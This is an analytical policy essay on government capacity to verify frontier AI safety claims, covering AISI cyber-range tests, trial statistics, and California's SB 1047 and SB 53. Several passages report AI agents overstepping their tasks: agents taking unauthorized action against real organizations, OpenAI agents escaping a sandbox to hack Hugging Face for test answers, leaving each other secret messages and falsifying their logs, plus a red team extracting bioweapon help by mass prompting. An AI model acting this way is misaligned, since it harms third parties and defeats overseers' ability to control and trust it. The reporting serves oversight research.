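On December 1, 2026, AISI published a test of whether three OpenAI models could break into a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, without human help. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says this range, Zero Energy, had "no intentionally planted route to compromise". In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find.

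Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test network, which belongs to a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with input from the National Cyber Security Centre, followed many standard defensive practices, and had experts review the security design. For the test, AISI blocked internet access and disabled the safeguards that OpenAI normally uses to limit help with hacking.

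GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts.

The median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some press coverage led with the fastest run, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That run, which was not typical, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

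The test network had automated defenses but no security team watching it, so the results can't show whether the models would escape notice in a real company. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to get through. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than they did in this test.

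Running the test cost much less than building the range. The 23 successes came to less than $7,000 if each cost about the median, whereas the range took AISI five months to build. One specialist at the institute's salary ceiling costs about £60,000 (some $80,000) over five months, and the project surely needed more than one. AISI had meant the range to stay challenging for some time, but the two Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

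Running costs also depend heavily on the model. A run of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A supervisor would probably find it easier to pay for the runs than to retain a team that can keep building harder tests.

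OpenAI had already rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier in its own safety framework, and AISI said its test results supported that rating. A developer that rates a dangerous model as safe would be a harder case.

### The setup error

AISI misconfigured its Zero Energy test, giving the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore much stronger evidence about how well models can move around inside a company's network than about how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

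The score of 12 out of 12 is correct, so analyzing it would not reveal that the models could reach systems that should have been closed to them. A checker would need the configuration files or the logs of the runs, and enough knowledge of networks to spot the error in them.

AISI disclosed the mistake. A developer that made a similar mistake could easily omit it from a published summary, or not know about it.

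Setup errors can also make a model look safer than it is. In some runs of a test AISI conducted in July 2026, a faulty task description led the AI agents to believe they could not solve the problem within the task's intended scope, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. A model that gives up because a task looks impossible scores the same as one that lacks the skill.

### No dangerous successes in 50 trials

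Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no dangerous help in 50 trials. A model that gives dangerous help 2% of the time would produce the same result more than a third of the time, so the trials don't prove that the true rate is zero.

A standard calculation shows how high the true success rate could plausibly be. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of 50 trials without a success is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper limit. At any higher rate, 50 trials would produce no successes less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this limit, giving 6% for 50 trials without a success and 1% for 300.

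The difference between 6% and 1% is large in practice because a malicious user can keep asking. Someone who makes 20 attempts has a 71% chance of at least one success if the true rate is 6%, and an 18% chance if it is 1%.

Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean trials. That is easy when each trial is a short question, but at $168 a run it would cost about $500,000. AISI has released a tool that helps by running more trials where the result is still uncertain and stopping where the estimate is precise enough.

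By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. These calculations assume that one run does not affect another. In AISI's July test, some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs gave less information than the same number of independent runs would have.

Even with independent trials, the 6% limit applies only to the model, prompts and settings that the developer actually used. A supervisor would need answers to several more questions, and each calls on a different part of technical capacity:

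| Question | What the supervisor needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| How hard did the testers try? | Skilled staff, and computing power to repeat the trials |
| Which version of the model did they test? | Access to the released model and to the developer's records |
| Were the safeguards on? | Access to the model both with and without them |
| Did the test work as intended? | Access to logs and settings, and staff who can read them |
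| Would more trials change the result? | Money and computing power |
| What if the developer will not say? | Legal authority |

Effort probably makes the biggest difference to what a test finds. The New York Times watched AISI's red team try to get instructions for making a biological weapon from an unnamed chatbot. The chatbot refused direct requests and complied only after the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts. If the team had stopped after 50 requests typed by hand, it might well have reported no successful attempts.

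Test results also depend on which version of a model is tested. A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an AISI range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also solved a second range that no earlier model had passed, so it probably was more capable. If a developer tested the earlier version and released the later one, its published figure would be correct for the version it tested but would not describe the one it was selling.

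A supervisor would want test results both with and without safeguards. Testing without them shows what the model can do, and so what could happen if someone stole its weights or bypassed its safeguards. Results with safeguards on show what an ordinary user is likely to get. If a developer reports zero successes in that setting, the safeguards held against those particular attempts, but the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. The Zero Energy results, by contrast, may not show what ordinary users can get from the released model, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and OpenAI said it then launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help.

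### The risks of testing dangerous models

Public testers can also cause harm themselves. AISI's July test compared two cyber ranges over 122 runs with several models. AISI switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed access to the open internet, which it considered common practice at the time. According to AISI, an agent went beyond its task in 10 of the runs and took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. The investigation found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

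AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour. They had relied on general monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the test as it ran. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

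A public body that tests models therefore needs security engineers as well as people who can design tests, and it has to accept some legal and political risk. A new state agency with a handful of staff probably shouldn't start with this kind of work. It could begin with tests that don't need internet access, or by critically reviewing other people's results.

### Public pay and recruitment

AISI's salary ceiling is £145,000, or about $195,000. According to The New York Times, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, which are worth at least ten times that ceiling. Those offers may not be typical of the market, but an ordinary government pay rise would not close a gap of that size.

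Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay. Some of its staff call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they accept a large pay cut for a few years because they think the work is important. They also get to examine unreleased models from several competing companies, which few other employers can offer. If developers stopped sharing those models, AISI would probably find it harder to hire.

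Testers who join a government institute for a limited time may be reluctant to upset a developer they expect to work for next. Rules on financial interests help with conflicts from investments people already hold, but following them can be expensive. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 its value looked likely to reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. A government that asks every recruit to sell such stakes will lose some good candidates.

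AISI could afford to pay more. Doubling the pay of 100 technical staff at the pay ceiling would cost another £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of its present budget. Their pay would still be far below the companies' best offers, and ministers might find it hard to explain such salaries to other civil servants.

### Testing in-house or buying it in

A government can avoid the pay problem by hiring a private evaluator, which can set its own salaries. One such company, Irregular, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in the main set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small agency could buy such a test when it needed one, without spending years building a team. It could also switch suppliers if the tests became too easy, whereas AISI has to replace Zero Energy itself.

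Irregular's results also show why it helps to have more than one tester. GPT-6 Astra scored 38% on Irregular's challenges, up from 15% for the earlier model. On Zero Energy, the earlier model never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every completed run. Both results could be accurate, because a model completes a long task only if it gets every essential step right, so a moderate improvement on each step can take it from always failing to always succeeding. An agency that had bought only one of the tests would have formed a rather different idea of how fast the danger was growing.

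The main argument for testing in-house is independence. Private evaluators often need developers' cooperation to get access. Those that also depend on developers for future business would feel some of the same pressure as Boeing's Authorized Representatives, who had a more direct conflict because Boeing employed them. Embedded assessors have a related problem if the developer sets the terms of their access. Government staff can also use secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, which officials would hesitate to give a contractor.

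In-house testing also keeps expertise within government. An institute that has built and broken into its own cyber ranges will be better at assessing a developer's report on a similar test, and can advise ministers at short notice. If a contractor does all the work, the government may have no staff who can judge the results, and would then have to trust the contractor instead of the developer.

Most governments will probably do some of both. AISI funds outside researchers and has said it intends to have METR review its July incident. A US state is unlikely to spend $88 million a year on this, so the sensible minimum is probably a few well-paid specialists who can decide what to test, write the contract and read the raw results. They would need the legal right to see the developer's logs, because otherwise a contractor could repeat the developer's mistake without anyone noticing.

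## California's proposed Board of Frontier Models, 2024

In 2024 the California Legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, which initially proposed a state office to review developers' safety claims. Legislators later added a board above the office, then removed the office and kept the board. Both houses passed the bill in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The board never met, so the evidence about it comes from versions of the bill and from what companies and legislators wrote while the design was changing.

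The bill dealt with "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists 12 versions between February and September, and three of them show how the supervisory body changed:

| | February 7 | July 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | In the Department of Technology | In the Government Operations Agency, under the board | None |
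| Board of Frontier Models | None | Five members | Nine members |
| Board's power | None | Supervises the Division | Approves regulations and guidance |
| Who writes the guidance | Division | Division | Government Operations Agency |
| Who receives certifications and incident reports | Division | Division | Attorney General |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |
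| Dedicated funding | Fees | Fees | None |

### An office in the Department of Technology

The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) put the Frontier Model Division in the department that approves and oversees the state's computer projects. It did not set the number of the division's staff or their qualifications.

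The bill gave the Division a fair amount of information. Before training a model, a developer could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out dangerous abilities. This freed the developer from most of the bill's other duties, but it had to explain its reasons to the Division under penalty of perjury. A developer that reached the same conclusion only after testing the finished model had to submit "the specific methodology and results" of its tests. Developers that could not rule out dangerous abilities had to file a certification every year, and the Division could ask them to include other useful information.

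The requirement to submit methods and results made sense, because a claim that a model is safe is the claim that most needs checking. A good reviewer could have noticed from those documents that there were too few trials, or that the results did not support a conclusion. The reviewer would have missed a broken test, because the Division had no right to use the model or read the logs. The February version could therefore have passed the practical test for errors visible on paper, if the department hired people able to spot them.

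The determination before training was a weaker idea. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a "catch-22" because a developer had to determine whether a model was dangerous before training it, but could only find out by training it. In June an Assembly committee removed the exemption. The same amendments deleted the duty to submit methods and results, along with the Division's power to ask for other information. The Legislature had meanwhile also required developers to make the annual certification, which now contained less, under penalty of perjury.

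### Five seats above the Division

The board also came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its analysis for a hearing on June 18, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), explains why. The committee was giving the Division new powers to accredit the private auditors developers would have to hire and to change the computing thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. Together these powers would let the Division decide who was subject to the law and how strictly it applied, so the committee wanted a board over the Division to provide transparency, accountability and public participation.

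The committee also moved the Division out of the Department of Technology and into that department's parent, the Government Operations Agency.

The Governor would appoint three of the five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the AI industry, one from academia and one from the open-source community, whose developers publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one member, with no qualifications required. The committee hoped this mix of perspectives would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias".

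Reserving seats for interest groups is a reasonable way to address the fear that an office will favor one side, but it doesn't make the office better at interpreting test reports. No seat required experience running safety tests, and the academic could have come from any discipline. The text also had no conflict-of-interest rule for members, so the industry seat could have gone to an employee of a developer that the Division would have supervised.

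The Governor kept considerable control even though the appointments were split. The Governor chose a majority of the members and could appoint an executive officer to run the board's administration. The Senate could reject a nominee, but a Governor who disliked the Division's work could replace the executive officer at any time.

Two weeks after creating the board, the Legislature dropped accreditation, one of the powers that had justified it. The July 3 text replaced that power with advice on how to conduct audits. The board kept the power to change the thresholds.

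### The Division's duties in July

The July text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), gave the Division a long list of work. It had to:

- review developers' annual certifications and publish a summary of its findings
- receive reports of safety incidents within 72 hours and publish them in anonymized form
- issue guidance and standards on how to prevent critical harms
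- update the computing thresholds by regulation every year, starting by January 2027
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations
- describe the kinds of AI event that might justify a state of emergency, and appoint a committee to advise the Governor on declaring one
- charge fees to cover its costs
- draft model jury instructions for lawsuits under the bill.

The jury instructions had to explain how to tell whether one developer's safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, was better or worse than others'. The Division would have been well suited to write them because it would have held a copy of every developer's protocol and could have compared them, which no single company could do.

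A reader who knew the industry could often have guessed the company behind an anonymous incident report, because so few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, even in 2026.

The emergency work required abilities that nothing else in the bill provided. A report that arrives after three days helps the state learn from an incident but is of little use while a model is still causing harm. AISI could stop its July 2026 test quickly because its own staff were watching the network, whereas the Division would have depended on the developer to notice and report a problem.

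Setting thresholds would have been the hardest technical job. The July text treated a fine-tuned model as a new model, with a new responsible developer, once someone had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it. The Assembly committee doubted this figure. According to leaked specifications that the committee thought roughly right, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. But according to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's training data was 65 million times that size. A change in behavior need not be dangerous, so the comparison doesn't settle where the threshold should be. To find out, the Division would have had to fine-tune and test models, or pay someone else to do it.

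### One certification, from developer to public

Under the July text, a company planning to release a new frontier model in 2028 would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training the model and send the Division a copy. The protocol would have had to name the tests and results that would give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and describe the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

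After training, the company would assess the model, add safeguards and release it without needing government approval. It would have to certify that it had complied with the bill within 30 days of the release and every year after that. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign the annual certification under penalty of perjury. The annual certification would have to cover the harms the model might cause, the outcome of the company's assessment, and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent those harms. It would also have to describe the testing and the documents the officer had reviewed, and include the latest audit report.

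The Division would then read the certification, probably alongside the protocol. If the protocol promised 300 trials of whether the model would help make a pathogen, and the certification described only 50, a careful reader would notice and would know that 50 clean trials prove little. But if a setup error had made the model give up, the two documents could still look consistent. The threat of perjury would not help either, because an officer who believes a false statement does not commit perjury by certifying it.

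The Division would have needed the company's test logs to look further, but the text gave it no right to demand them. It could, however, demand records from the operators of large computing clusters about the customers who trained models there.

At the end of its review, the Division would publish "summarized findings". If it suspected a violation, it could advise the Attorney General, who could sue for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The review was annual and had no deadline tied to the model's release, so the public might have used the model for many months before the Division published any findings.

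The July Division therefore had a weaker case for passing the practical test than its February predecessor. It would have seen the company's full plan but only a description of what the company did. Auditors might have filled that gap, but they were not due until 2028. Even then, they would have checked that the company had followed the law, and the bill would not have required them to repeat any tests.

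### Fees and the cost of the Division

Under the February and July texts, the Division could have charged fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, which the Division could have spent only after the Legislature appropriated the money. The fees would have spared taxpayers the cost, but the Division would still have depended on the yearly budget.

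Filing fees also could not have paid for hiring the Division's first staff. The Assembly committee described the covered models as "not yet known to exist", and without models there would be no certifications and no fees. The staff would need to be in place before the first certification arrived, so the state would have had to lend or give the Division the money to hire them.

Once models appeared, fees could have paid for a small team. Ten specialists at AISI's salary ceiling would cost nearly $2 million a year. Split among the three models that Epoch AI counted in 2026, the fee would be $650,000 per model, less than 1% of the bill's $100 million minimum training cost. Computers, security and managers would raise the fee, but a company that can spend $100 million on training could afford several times as much.

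None of the main official texts set a budget or a number of staff. On cost, the Assembly committee's June analysis recorded only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", meaning it had to go to the committee that examines costs. For scale, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the Legislature's budget adviser, later estimated the cost of a different proposal for a California frontier AI commission at "tens of millions of dollars annually".

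### Objections and replies

Business groups disliked the Division from the start. In April, CalChamber (2024) complained about its "ambiguous and ambitious purview" and the duty to report incidents of "unsafe" behavior, a term left undefined. It thought this duty was incompatible with open-source models, since a developer would have to monitor everything that other people did with them. By July the Legislature had addressed much of this. An incident now had to "demonstrably" raise the risk of a critical harm, and a developer had to report on modified copies only if it controlled them.

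Open-source developers also feared that the bill's "full shutdown" requirement would force them to build a kill switch into every model. The June amendments excluded modified copies outside the developer's control, and the August amendments also excluded copies of the original model outside the developer's control. The bill also provided for an open-source seat on the board and, until August, an open-source advisory committee attached to the Division.

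Anthropic (2024), which the Division would have supervised, made the most detailed case against it. In a letter of July 23, the company asked the Legislature to eliminate the Division for three main reasons. It argued that AI safety was too new for a state office to know which precautions worked, and that a wrong standard could lock the industry into bad practice. It said the Division's mandate was broad and vague, so the Division's decisions might depend on its opinions or political agenda. It also said that state agencies "lack firsthand experience developing frontier models".

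Anthropic supported the first point with its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. This is good evidence against detailed rules but much weaker evidence against an office that reads reports, because someone outside the company also has to find such ambiguities.

The lack of experience was real, but a government can hire experienced people, as Britain did. California's bill made no similar provision, and the objection would have been weaker if the bill had set salaries high enough to recruit from developers.

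Anthropic proposed to replace supervision with deterrence. Companies would write and publish their own protocols. Before any catastrophe, the state would punish them mainly for dishonesty or for failing to follow their protocol. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the company would share liability. The Government Operations Agency would replace the Division, and its only task would be to raise the threshold so that the bill covered fewer models. Anthropic also wanted companies to have 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours, and wanted the bill not to mention perjury.

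Deterrence doesn't require the state to know the right precautions in advance. But a company can be wrong about its own model, and liability doesn't correct the mistake before someone gets hurt. Large damages may also exceed what the company can pay.

The bill's supporters responded mostly by stressing its narrow scope. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) lists its sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Encode Justice pointed out that the covered models would cost at least $100 million and did not yet publicly exist. The Assembly committee added that the bill created no licensing system, and that the Division had to base any new threshold on scientific literature and accepted standards. These are fair replies to the fear that the Division would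 burden startups, but they don't address Anthropic's point about experience.

In August the Legislature accepted much of Anthropic's proposal. It removed the Division and the penalty of perjury, and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care, but kept the 72-hour deadline. According to the summaries on CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the Attorney General replaced the Division as the recipient of compliance statements and incident reports.

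Wiener defended removing the Division by saying that the Attorney General had always enforced the bill. That was true of lawsuits, but the Division was supposed to read the technical filings first and advise the Attorney General on what it found. The August text did not assign that work to anyone specific.

Before the amendments, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned Wiener on August 2 of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" to the industry. The amendments did not end the opposition. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) in Washington acknowledged the changes on August 19 but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

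### Nine seats and no Division

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), enlarged the board to nine members:

| Seat | Who appoints |
|---|---|
| Open-source community | Governor |
| AI industry | Governor |
| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor |
| Expert in AI safety | Governor |
| Expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor |
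| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members, no qualifications stated | Senate Rules Committee |

The Senate would again confirm the Governor's choices. This board would have been much better informed than the one in the July text, because at least three of the new seats covered dangers that safety tests look for. But no seat required experience running those tests. The AI safety expert could have been a policy researcher, and the weapons expert might never have used a language model.

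The final text also added conflict-of-interest rules that barred members from taking instructions from anyone or holding a financial interest in an entity that the board regulated. The industry member would therefore probably have come from a company too small for the bill to cover, or have left a large developer and sold any stock in it. Unlike the FDA's rules, the text had no waiver for an expert whom the state badly needed. It did not restrict where members had worked before or could work afterward.

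Members could serve for at most eight years in a row, and whoever appointed them could remove them at any time, which is in tension with the ban on taking instructions. The Governor again controlled a majority, with five of the nine seats. The split offered some protection against a mass dismissal like the Cyber Safety Review Board's, because the Legislature's four appointees would have stayed even if a Governor had dismissed the other five.

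The board's main power would have been to approve the regulations and guidance that the Government Operations Agency wrote. By January 2027, and every year after, the agency would have had to update the computing thresholds, set binding rules for auditors and issue guidance on preventing critical harms. If the board had refused to approve a new threshold, the old one of 10²⁶ operations would have stayed in force.

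A vote to lower the threshold might have made no difference, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and neither the agency nor the board could change that figure. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations would cost $10 million to $100 million, so lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would not have covered any more models. As computing gets cheaper, even some models above 10²⁶ would fall below the cost minimum and no longer be covered. The Assembly committee had recognized this problem in June and noted that only the Legislature could fix it.

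The proposed board would have had no power to inspect a developer, decide whether a protocol was adequate or order a company to do anything. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection exaggerated the board's role by describing it as a new state agency to oversee the development of frontier models.

### Who would have done the technical work

The July board would have supervised an office whose staff read developers' filings every year, so members could have asked the staff whether the thresholds were missing dangerous models. The final board would have had an executive officer if the Governor chose to appoint one, but the text mentioned no technical staff. The reactor committee's part-time members, by contrast, can rely on support staff and government engineers.

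The final text also sent compliance statements, incident reports and redacted protocols only to the Attorney General. Neither the board nor the Government Operations Agency would have received them, even though the agency had to set thresholds based partly on which models had proved dangerous. The Attorney General might have shared them informally, but the text did not require it. The board would therefore have failed the practical test, because it would have had no safety reports to check for errors.

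The Attorney General was better placed, because that office could ask for the full protocol and the full audit report. The bill also required companies to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but it did not give the Attorney General a routine right to see those records. The office's lawyers would have needed a reason to suspect a problem, and then technical advice that the bill no longer provided.

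Private auditors, hired and paid by developers, would have done most of the checking. They could have seen unredacted material, which gave them better access than any public body had in any of the three versions. But the audits could have begun in January 2026, and the agency had until January 2027 to write the rules for them. For up to a year, auditors would have had only general good practice to follow, and little of it existed in this field.

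Anthropic (2024) raised a further problem in its August 21 letter to Newsom, though by then it thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The bill required auditors to check compliance with every part of it, including the duty to take "reasonable care", and Anthropic feared that badly written rules could draw audits away from the core safety questions. Developers had to undergo the audits but did not have to adopt their recommendations. A year later Anthropic was more critical, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the bill.

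The agency writing those rules would have started with no more experience of frontier models than the Division, and without the fees and yearly reports the Division would have received. It would probably have relied on federal work, because the final text required its audit rules and guidance to be consistent with that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is thinly funded.

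## California's reporting law without a board, 2024 to 2026

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) mentions the Board of Frontier Models once, to explain what the bill would create, and raises no objection to it. He vetoed the bill because of other provisions, which also ended the proposal for a board. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, gave the state so few decisions to make that a board would have had almost nothing to vote on.

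### The veto and the 2025 report

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill chose which models to cover by their training cost and computing power. He thought smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted the rules to depend partly on how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and to be based on evidence about how AI's abilities were developing. The US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies had begun to gather that evidence. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act without Congress.

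The complaint about size had little effect on SB 53, which drops the $100 million cost condition but still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small company with a dangerous specialized model would probably fall outside both bills. The Legislature more or less admitted this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may need further legislation.

The demand for evidence mattered more. After the veto, a working group of outside experts drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which summed up its approach as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains that AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. On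 this reasoning, the state should let companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, but require them to disclose the evidence. Government can then check the companies' claims, and legislators will know more when they write the next law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the working group's recommendations. The bill kept more of the recommendations on disclosure than of those on outside checking. The 2025 report favored outside evaluation, but the findings at the start of SB 53 list only whistleblower protections and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency. A large developer must describe its approach to outside assessment and report how much outsiders took part in testing each model, but the law appears to allow it to report that they took no part.

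Supporters saw the law's narrowness as an advantage. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for transparency rules that generate evidence. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves more room for experiment than technical mandates or approval before release. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, instead attributed the narrowness to tech industry lobbying to weaken the bill. These accounts can both be true, since a light law that companies want for their own reasons may still be a sensible first step. Some changes also made the bill stricter. The July 2025 version covered risks of more than 100 deaths, and the final text lowered the threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

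### Who does the work under Senate Bill 53

The law divides the state's work among three existing offices:

| Office | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Incident reports, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Review incident reports, pass them to other officials, and summarize them yearly from 2027 |
| Department of Technology | Nothing from developers | Recommend changes to three definitions |
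| Attorney General | Reports from developers' employees | Sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation |

Cal OES takes submissions through a portal on the web page of its cybersecurity unit, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. That unit is a reasonable place to send a report about hacking, but a report about a model that helped with a pathogen would need a different reader, and the law doesn't specify one. It also sets no staff number, qualifications or budget for the work.

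By January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. At present, outsiders can only estimate which models pass the threshold. The Department cannot change the definitions itself, and its review does not have to cover the definition of a reportable incident, which turned out to be the more urgent problem.

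The maximum penalty the Attorney General can seek is $1 million. That is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for a large developer. A 2024 draft of the vetoed bill would have allowed a $10 million penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones.

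No office now writes guidance on how to prevent catastrophic harm, reads a yearly statement of compliance, or has a duty to give the Attorney General technical advice, all of which were part of the 2024 design. The Legislature also dropped mandatory audits, so the state has no auditors to write rules for. Thresholds now change only if the Legislature passes a bill.

The only regulations SB 53 lets Cal OES make are ones that accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for California's, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The federal rule doesn't need to require reports to California, so a developer that chose to follow it could lawfully stop telling Cal OES about incidents.

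SB 53 creates one appointed panel, whose 14 unpaid members would plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, and then disband. The panel has no supervisory role, and its work depends on the Legislature providing money. The cluster could eventually give California some of the computing power that testing requires, though the law doesn't mention that use.

Because there are no inspectors or compulsory auditors, employees are the most likely source of information that a developer did not choose to share. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, but only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but they have weaker protection when they report a danger that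 breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes SB 53's narrow eligibility to late amendments.

### Confidential reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

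There is good reason to keep some reports confidential. A report about an escaped AI agent may describe an unrepaired software flaw, and publishing it would help attackers. Confidentiality also lets a developer admit a mistake without telling its competitors, so its report may be franker than a public one.

As a result, outsiders can't check either the company or the state. METR could tell that Anthropic's public risk report was worded more firmly than the private one because it had read both. In California, a journalist who doubts a company's public account of an incident can't make that comparison, because a records request won't produce the report the company filed.

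The yearly summary due from Cal OES in 2027 will help a little, but it must be anonymous and covers only incidents. The law requires no public account of the internal-use summaries. It also lets Cal OES forward incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, federal officials and other state agencies, but does not give the same permission for internal-use summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes restrictions of this kind as confusing. Companies usually run their most capable models internally first, so these summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security. A state office is often the wrong body to act on that information.

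### OpenAI's escaped agents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated computing environment without open internet access. AI agents built on the models got out through a flaw in an internal service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using, and 700 joined the attack.

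Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to a test it had run. The public therefore learned of the incident partly because the victim noticed it.

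The event was reportable only if at least one of the models had passed the law's computing threshold, which OpenAI would know, and the event fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four require actual harm, and they are excluded because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth is deception of the developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

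Arnold and Llerena went through these conditions in July and thought the deception was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs.

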